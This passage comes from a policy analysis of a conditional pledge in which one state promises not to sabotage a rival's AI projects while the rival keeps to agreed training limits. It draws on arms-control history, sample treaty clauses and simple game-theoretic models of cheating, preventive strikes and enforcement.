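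This gives some support to the idea that compliance protects a state. But Iran might still have been complying in 2025 if the United States had stayed in the deal, and B's government would surely consider that before trusting an American promise. All three of Pauly's reasons for fear also applied. The United States had disputes with Iran that the deal did not cover, Israel had never accepted the deal, and the United States later bombed sites at Natanz and Fordow that Iran had opened to inspectors.

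The negotiations that followed tried to tie rewards more closely to compliance. HNGN's *US and Iran reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire* (2026) reports that a first round of talks, held in Pakistan after a ceasefire, failed in April. By June the two governments had a framework agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that American officials read journalists a draft requiring Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. The draft would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. In Japan Today's *Iran deal very close; signing possible in coming days, U.S. official says*, an official said Iran would get one reward for handing over the uranium and another for dismantling facilities.

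Rewarding each step as it is taken lets both sides limit their losses, but a waiver that the next president can cancel does little to prevent a repeat of 2018, when the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. The two governments even described the new bargain differently. Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would readmit inspectors, while an Iranian spokesman said that the talks had not gone into nuclear details (Magyar Hírlap, *Vance*, 2026). The framework aimed for a final agreement within 60 days, but the two sides were still negotiating in November (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

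### Libya and Ukraine

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Cebul and colleagues note that he had repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. The allies said that the Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians, a purpose unrelated to Libya's old weapons programs. A promise not to sabotage those programs would not have covered the intervention. But North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had made itself vulnerable by disarming.

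The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 is closer to a promise not to attack. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and President Vladimir Putin argued that year that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Russia began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

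The Budapest Memorandum covered all of Ukraine and provided for consultations, but not for inspectors or a judge. Ukraine also couldn't take back its warheads if the promise was broken, because they were gone. Under an AI pledge, B would keep most of its chips and all of its engineers, so it could resume training if A broke its promise. That gives A a reason to keep its promise for as long as it worries about what B could build.

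### Costs that would hold A to its word

In their study of how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to destroy rival states, Patell and Guest compare several ways to make such a promise credible. One is "tying hands," which means arranging to suffer a loss only if one breaks the promise. A public pledge does this by putting the government's reputation at risk. In their model, the promise holds if

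V ≤ m

where V is what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its word and m is what it would lose. They doubt that reputation alone is enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

Sunk costs, which a government pays whether or not it keeps its word, are less effective. If A paid for the commission's headquarters, B would learn little about A's intentions, because A would be willing to pay even if it planned to attack later. This result largely applies to a non-sabotage pledge too.

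Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country once powerful AI has made it far richer and stronger. This is less of a problem for a non-sabotage pledge if both states accept limits that prevent either from gaining such a lead. Breaking the promise would then gain A only a delay in B's program, which a realistic penalty might outweigh. If B alone accepted limits, A could pull so far ahead that it no longer cared about the penalty.

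Their "type shift" problem is that a government with good intentions may change its mind or lose power. In their model, a rival holds back from preventive war only if

p ≤ c / L

where p is the chance of such a change, c is the cost of the war to the rival and L is what the rival would lose if the promise failed. If the loss would be ten times the cost of the war, the rival will accept at most a 10% chance of betrayal.

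This problem applies fully to a non-sabotage pledge. The Iran deal, for example, lasted only 18 months after an American election. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a 5% chance each year of getting a government willing to break its promise. The chance of this happening is about 10% within two years and about 23% within five. B could ask A to reaffirm the promise publicly after every change of government. A refusal would at least give B an early warning.

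### Laws, mutual promises and chips held abroad

A mutual pledge helps because a state that attacks gives up its own protection. This works best between states with similar abilities to hurt each other's projects. If A had few data centers, B's promise not to attack them would be worth little to A.

Legislation could bind a future government more tightly than a president's promise. The Iran deal was a president's political commitment, and his successor left it without asking Congress. A treaty would be only somewhat safer, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on his own authority. Congress could also forbid spending on sabotage of protected sites while the promise was in force. A later Congress could repeal that law, but B would see the debate.

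American law already requires a president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert action in advance. But Patell and Guest point out that the president can restrict the notice to eight senior members, or withhold it and explain later "in a timely fashion." They suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline and informing more committees. They also warn that a law's definitions may be too narrow. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would miss most attacks on a training run. China's legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party, so similar Chinese laws would reassure Washington much less.

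A could also place something valuable in another country. Patell and Guest suggest chips, which A could keep using remotely but the host could seize or destroy if A broke its word. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, losing 100,000 chips for a year would cost A about $1.75 billion. That may be too little to deter a government that thinks sabotage would prevent a catastrophe. Both states would also need to trust the host, and it would have to be a country A couldn't easily intimidate.

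For this to work, somebody has to establish that A was responsible, so the commission should judge A's conduct as well as B's:

> The commission will investigate any complaint that State A has sabotaged a protected site. If three members find that it did, the host country will switch off State A's chips there for one year, and State B may suspend the limits. A dispute about trade, territory or any subject other than the limits will not be grounds for State A to suspend or end its promise, or for State B to suspend the limits.

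The last sentence follows Pauly's advice to separate demands. If A could threaten B's data centers over a trade dispute, keeping to the ceiling would not make B safe. The rule would be hardest to keep in a war over Taiwan, because each side would see the other's data centers as military targets.

B may also worry about what its first declaration will reveal. A could privately tell B which undeclared sites A already knows about, and the pledge could give B 90 days to declare any others without penalty.

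### When the limits should end

B will find it easier to trust A if B knows how long it has to keep the limits and what would loosen them. A fixed term has a drawback for A, as American complaints about the Iran deal's expiry dates show. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none with a specific test for when it had achieved its purpose and could end. Most set time limits or let members withdraw.

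Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a ceiling on training. The grades are his own judgments, but the problems he identifies are useful to a drafter.

| Condition for relaxing the ceiling | Does it track the danger? | Can both states verify it? | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A date arrives | Poorly | Easily | Developers prepare to race as soon as it does |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Partly | Easily | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limits |
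| States create a joint AI project | Partly | Easily | One state can block it by staying out |
| Safety research makes enough progress | Well | Partly | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |

Scher and colleagues would combine several such conditions, including years of success in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. This fits the danger best, but B might doubt that A would ever admit that researchers had done enough. Finke suggests a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organization proposed conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

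He would also let a state withdraw after an extraordinary event with four months' notice. The event he has in mind is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up, and four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a leading data center. For a non-sabotage pledge this creates a new risk, because A could withdraw and attack B even though B had kept every limit. The pledge can make that less attractive by keeping A bound for longer than B:

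> This pledge lasts five years, and the states may extend it by two years at a time. They will decide whether to extend it at least one year before it ends. If they do not extend it, the training ceiling will double every three months during the last year, while inspections and State A's promise continue. Either state may withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' public notice. If State B withdraws, the limits and State A's promise end together. If State A withdraws while State B is keeping to the limits, the limits end after four months, but State A's promise continues for another eight months.

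Raising the ceiling gradually avoids a single day on which B becomes free to train anything and A becomes free to attack. If A leaves without cause, the eight extra months keep it bound by its promise while B trains without limits. A may call this unfair if a third country really is catching up, but that would be a reason for the two states to agree to raise the ceiling for both, which they can do without ending the promise.

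## Testing whether the condition deters cheating and lowers the incentive to strike first

Even if State B believes the promise, it will keep to the limits only if that serves it better than cheating. State A will keep its promise only if waiting serves it better than attacking at once. Theories about the causes of war explain how both conditions could fail, and a small model shows which facts matter most.

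### Why a state might attack early

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that knew how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explains why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by bluffing. Another is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal that both sides would accept today.

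The second problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 50 points a year for two years. If they fight, the winner gets everything for the remaining years, and A loses 5 points from the fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year, because AI will have strengthened B's forces by then. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 points to A. If A waits, B can offer it at most this year's 50 points. B would have no reason to offer anything next year, because a war then would be worth 0.1 × 50 − 5 = 0 points to A. A therefore attacks, although both states would be better off if B could commit to sharing next year too.

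A's incentive to strike first depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, a war next year would be worth 20 points, and A could get as much as 70 by waiting. Limits on B's AI reduce that incentive because they keep the shift small, while a promise by A not to attack doesn't affect the shift.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to a race for superintelligence and describes the inability to commit as the more dangerous one.

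In 1960, Schelling described another route to war, the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Arnold sees a similar danger in MAIM. Each government could reason that its rival will attack if the rival thinks superintelligence is close, and decide to attack first.

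The comparison with the burglar is imperfect. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker, but if A bombed B's data centers, B would still have its bombers and most of its hackers. Striking first would protect A's data centers only if B needed its AI systems to attack them, which will become more likely as AI does more of the hacking. A might also strike first to avoid being the only one to lose its AI program.

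### Whether State B would comply

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Let d be the chance that A attacks if B breaks the limits, and f the chance if B keeps to them. B loses C if A attacks and gains G from a breach that nobody stops. The pledge gives A no legal permission to attack, so d and f describe what B thinks A would do in practice.

If B complies, it expects to lose fC. If B cheats, it expects to gain (1 − d)G and lose dC. Complying is at least as good for B when

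(d − f)C ≥ (1 − d)G

The left side is the extra damage B risks by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain. Suppose that d = 0.8, C = 5 and G = 10, and that A rarely attacks a state that complies, so f = 0.05:

- Extra damage risked: (0.8 − 0.05) × 5 = 3.75
- Expected gain: (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2

B complies. Suppose instead that B thinks A is as likely as not to attack even if B complies, so f = 0.5. The extra damage falls to (0.8 − 0.5) × 5 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so B cheats. A's threat is as strong as before, but its assurance is too weak. With these numbers, B complies as long as f is no higher than 0.4, so it can tolerate considerable doubt about A's word.

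Deterrence fails much more easily if sabotage only delays B's project. Suppose B keeps half of G even when A attacks. Its expected gain from cheating is then

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

This is well above 3.75, so B cheats even though A would almost never attack it if it complied. Even a perfect assurance (f = 0) would raise the extra damage only to 4. To deter B, an attack would have to do at least 8 in damage to B, or leave B with no more than about 22% of the gain.

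An earlier clause requires two different kinds of evidence before the commission can find a breach. If each method independently catches 80% of breaches, both will catch only 64%. False findings almost disappear, with f = 0.0025, but B now risks about 3.2 in extra damage for an expected gain of 3.6, so it cheats. Making the second method much better than the first solves this. If an alarm brings inspectors who confirm 95% of real breaches, d rises to 0.76 and B risks 3.8 to gain 2.4, so it complies. The right of quick entry therefore provides much of the deterrence, as well as protecting B from false accusations.

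### Whether State A would wait

Suppose that A would lose 20 by striking today, through retaliation, lost trade and condemnation, and that the strike would end the danger. A loses 100 if B commits a breach that A fails to stop. If A waits, it will strike after 80% of breaches and, by mistake, in 5% of cases where B has complied. A's expected loss from waiting depends on how likely it thinks a breach is and on how much it would lose by striking later.

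| What happens if A waits | Breach 10% likely, later strike costs 20 | Breach 50% likely, later strike costs 20 | Breach 10% likely, later strike costs 60 | Breach 50% likely, later strike costs 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B cheats and A misses it | 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 | 2 | 10 |
| B cheats and A strikes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24 |
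| B complies and A strikes by mistake | 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 60 = 1.5 |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **4.5** | **18.5** | **9.5** | **35.5** |

If a later strike would bring A no greater loss than one today, A waits at both 10% and 50%, though at 50% the margin is small. If B's preparations would raise the loss from a later strike to 60, A still waits at 10% but strikes now at 50%, because the expected loss from waiting is 35.5 and the loss from striking now is 20. The probability at which A stops waiting falls from about 54% to about 26%.

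A's suspicion and B's fear also reinforce each other. A judges how likely B is to cheat partly by whether B would gain from cheating, which depends on whether B expects A to attack anyway. If both expect restraint, A waits and B complies. If A becomes suspicious and starts preparing a strike, B may notice, conclude that complying won't protect it, and cheat.

### Comparing a conditional pledge with the alternatives

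The table below uses the same numbers, and every strike lowers A's payoff by 20. It assumes that A puts the chance of B exceeding the ceiling at 50% when B would gain from doing so and 10% when it wouldn't. Without a pledge there is no agreed ceiling, so "cheating" means training beyond the level the pledge would have set.

| | d | f | Extra damage B risks by cheating | B's expected gain | A's cost of waiting | Result |
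| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 23 | B goes ahead and A strikes now |
| Unconditional pledge, fully believed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | B goes ahead and A has reason to break its word |
| Conditional pledge | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 2 | 4.5 | B complies and A waits |

The conditional pledge does best largely because of the values chosen for f. If B already expected A not to attack it while it stayed below the ceiling, f would be 0.05 without any pledge, and signing one would change nothing. If A signed but its intelligence services kept attacking on suspicion, f would stay at 0.5 and the pledge would fail. The benefit comes from the inspections, the commission and A's actual restraint.

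Under an unconditional pledge, A gains by breaking its word whenever it thinks the chance of a breach is above 20%, because it loses 20 if it strikes and 100 if a breach goes unstopped. Patell and Guest make the same comparison between the losses from a war and the loss it would prevent.

Mazarr, a RAND researcher, prefers an unconditional promise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would add better intelligence, continued American investment in AI and, above all, defenses that could absorb an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest.

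Fearon also doubts that AI would cause such a large shift in power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI won't let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never fully test its plan. If he is right, A would lose far less than 100 from an unstopped breach. If the loss were below 20, A would have no reason to strike even under an unconditional promise. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

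If A expects to lose little from a breach, it has little reason to strike first but also little reason to punish a breach, and B will know that. The conditional pledge works best when A is worried enough to respond to a breach but not so worried that it strikes before one happens.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

MAIM's critics doubt that A could stop a determined rival. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that a forbidden project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens the state with losses greater than the project is worth. Studies of deterrence often find denial more stable, and MAIM relies mainly on denial, but MIRI expects sabotage only to slow a project down.

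Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and restore an earlier saved copy. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to reach different kinds of chips in buildings run by different companies, and staff could cut the power before it spread far. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Missiles would have similar trouble reaching enough sites. Mazarr goes further, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

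Barnett and Scher raise the related possibility that sabotage will stop working after repeated use. The victim learns from each attack how to block the method used, so A might eventually run out of ways to enforce the limits.

In *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, two tabletop exercises about a race to advanced AI, the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. According to MIRI, the analyst who reported this had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes could halt AI development. He called this "a limited sample" and did not say how many games there were.

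These games are weak evidence about what sabotage could achieve, because the organizers and players decide how well an attack works, but they are better evidence about how people might behave. Players treated covert sabotage as a normal part of the competition and did not give up their own projects when attacked. If real governments did the same, A's threat would not be enough to keep B below the ceiling.

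*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a war game about the race to superintelligence in which countries that had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflict. Organizers could test a conditional pledge cheaply by running the same scenario with and without it and recording how often players cheat or strike first.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would keep a rival from pursuing superintelligence. They point out that a rival that gives up superintelligence loses much the same thing as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. In the model, C would then be zero, because it measures only what B loses in an attack beyond the forbidden project.

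A conditional pledge gives B more to lose by cheating, because its permitted data centers and AI services are safe from sabotage only while it complies. C therefore depends on how valuable B's permitted AI industry is. This is an argument against a ceiling so low that B has little worth protecting.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend money on defenses, and might choose less alarming research methods to avoid it. If the rival ignored repeated warnings, other governments would at least learn how determined it was. They doubt that a state expecting such a response would press on.

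That is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to gain time, but a conditional pledge must also make B prefer compliance. In the model, B doesn't prefer it if it can keep half the gain. A would then have to increase the penalty for cheating. MIRI fears that this would mean threatening targets unrelated to AI, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. The pledge offers safer penalties, such as the surrender of chips or a suspension of chip sales.

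Weak sabotage does make an early strike less attractive. If any strike removes only half the danger and the chance of a breach is 50%, A's expected loss from striking now is 45, with 20 from the strike itself and 25 from the remaining danger. Its expected loss from waiting is 38.5, provided that a later strike itself takes no more than 20 from A. Waiting is therefore better for A by 6.5, up from 1.5, although B is now harder to deter.

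### Whether State A would carry out its threat

B also has to believe that A would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim's threats to retaliate might deter an attack. For example, the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

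In the model, the threat of retaliation could undo the condition. Suppose A thought a breach was 10% likely before its monitoring raised an alarm. With the error rates used here, the alarm raises that to 64%, so A expects to lose 64 if it does nothing. If striking meant losing only 20, A would do better to strike. But if retaliation raised the loss from striking to 70, A would hold back, and B could then cheat with little fear of attack.

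Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could try to create this situation by committing to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and making their progress difficult to judge. They admit that this is risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines and escalation ladders. If both countries did this, a conditional pledge between them would have almost no credible threat of sabotage behind it.

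Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to hit back after an attack, so they need weapons that will survive it and must know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the risk of disruption can deter the developer even if nobody could prove who caused the disruption.

This addresses several of the differences that Wildeford and Delaney list between nuclear weapons and AI, but it doesn't show that A would accept the risk of retaliation. Covert sabotage might lower that risk, but if the pledge requires A to announce the end of its promise before acting, B would know whom to suspect.

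Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. A pledge could help because A could more easily justify a firm response if B breached limits it had accepted. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," and a pledge would also weaken that complaint. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such threats self-defense against a rival's bid for total power.

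### Whether the threat makes a crisis more dangerous

Critics also worry that MAIM would make governments too quick to attack. Arnold describes a government with unclear evidence that its rival is close to a breakthrough. The government can wait for better information and risk being dominated, or attack and risk an unnecessary war. If it thinks domination would be worse, it will lean toward attacking on weak evidence. Mazarr quotes Rehman and his colleagues, who predicted that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

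Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push governments toward early attacks, and a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. They argue that inspections, agreed escalation ladders and talks about red lines would make the situation safer.

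They are probably right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but open threats could make it worse by encouraging both sides to place malicious code and plan strikes in advance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support for the critics. In its model of the US-China race, a single round of the game ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry even less stable.

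A conditional pledge should reduce the pressure to attack on weak evidence, since A would have an agreed way to check its suspicions. It is less certain that leaders would use it in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Leaders with the same belief might also bypass the commission, however short its deadlines were.

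### Whether a treaty would need much enforcement

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They conclude that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack before it is ready. Losing control of it would be catastrophic for its maker too. Even a system that stayed under control could give a few people enough power to end democracy in the country that built it.

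They therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0.

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is better when

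10q > q + 1, so q > 1/9

On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not need to be close to perfect. They also think enforcement would rarely be necessary, because governments that understood the danger would not want to race and the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough."

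They describe something close to a conditional pledge, in which one state credibly commits to cooperate as long as the other does. That commitment would be enough to persuade the other state to cooperate too. But they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the fear of national destruction, so they rely more on inspections, which let each state see that the other is still holding back.

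The result depends heavily on how bad each state thinks winning the race would be. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If a state expected 12 points from racing alone, it would race no matter what its rival did. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which restraint is much harder to justify. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will race. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

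Governments may well disagree with Katzke and Futerman about the dangers of winning. A leader who trusts the country's engineers, or who mainly wants the economic benefits, won't see the race as self-defeating. Root finds that accumulating risks shared by both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation, which suggests that much depends on persuading leaders those risks are real. A pledge that relied on this shared fear could have light enforcement, but if a government that wanted to win signed it, the threat of sabotage would have to deter cheating, and the doubts about sabotage would matter much more.

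### How the condition could backfire

A condition can give A an excuse to attack. Without a pledge, bombing B's data centers would look like aggression. After a finding of breach, A could present the same attack as enforcement, whatever the pledge said about force. Suppose this reduced the political damage to A from a strike from 20 to 10. A's threat would become more believable, but a government that already wanted to attack would have more reason to look for a breach. B can tolerate some of this risk only if the commission can publicly clear it of false accusations. In the model, B complies until f reaches 0.4.

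The condition could also encourage B to harden or hide its sites in case A breaks its word. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defenses that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry so that nobody would think a first strike could succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

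In the model, building defenses is most dangerous while the work is under way. If A would lose 20 by striking today but 60 once B has finished building, A strikes now when it sees a 50% chance of a breach. Once the defenses are complete, A would lose 60 by striking at any time, so it does better to wait, with an expected loss of 35.5. Finished defenses therefore lower the incentive to strike first, but they also make A's threat to respond to a breach less believable. A drafter has to choose between relying on defenses, which suits an unconditional promise, and keeping sites vulnerable enough for the condition to deter cheating.

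AI projects need some security in either case. Barnett and Scher note that they need enough to keep models from terrorists and other private groups, but not so much that a rival government can't see or disrupt the projects. No security measure can reliably keep out private groups while letting a rival government in. Under a pledge, B could use strong digital security and let inspectors see what its rival's hackers no longer could. Building data centers underground, by contrast, protects them from attack but does little to stop theft.

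A declared breach could also start a race. In a defense of its draft agreement, MIRI warns that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had their own chips and weren't sure that sabotage would work, they might abandon the limits and join the race. The danger is greater under a mutual pledge, because ending the bargain would free both leading AI powers at once.

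One way to limit these risks is to keep part of the bargain in force after a breach:

> Neither state will build AI sites underground, but each may protect its sites against theft and intrusion. If State A's promise ends, it ends only for the site in breach and for any site that State B closes to inspectors. State A will keep to its own development limits for 90 days after its promise ends, unless the commission finds that State B is still training above the ceiling.

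This gives B a reason to keep inspectors in its other data centers after a breach, and it denies A an excuse to destroy all of them. The 90 days give both governments time to restore the bargain before they start racing. But the clause also reduces the penalty for cheating. If B lost only 2 from an attack on a single site, cheating would add 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to its expected losses, less than its expected gain of 2, so B would cheat. Suspending chip sales after a finding could make up the difference. If B lost another 1 from the suspension, with the same chances of a correct or false finding, the added expected loss would rise to 2.25, just enough to make B comply.
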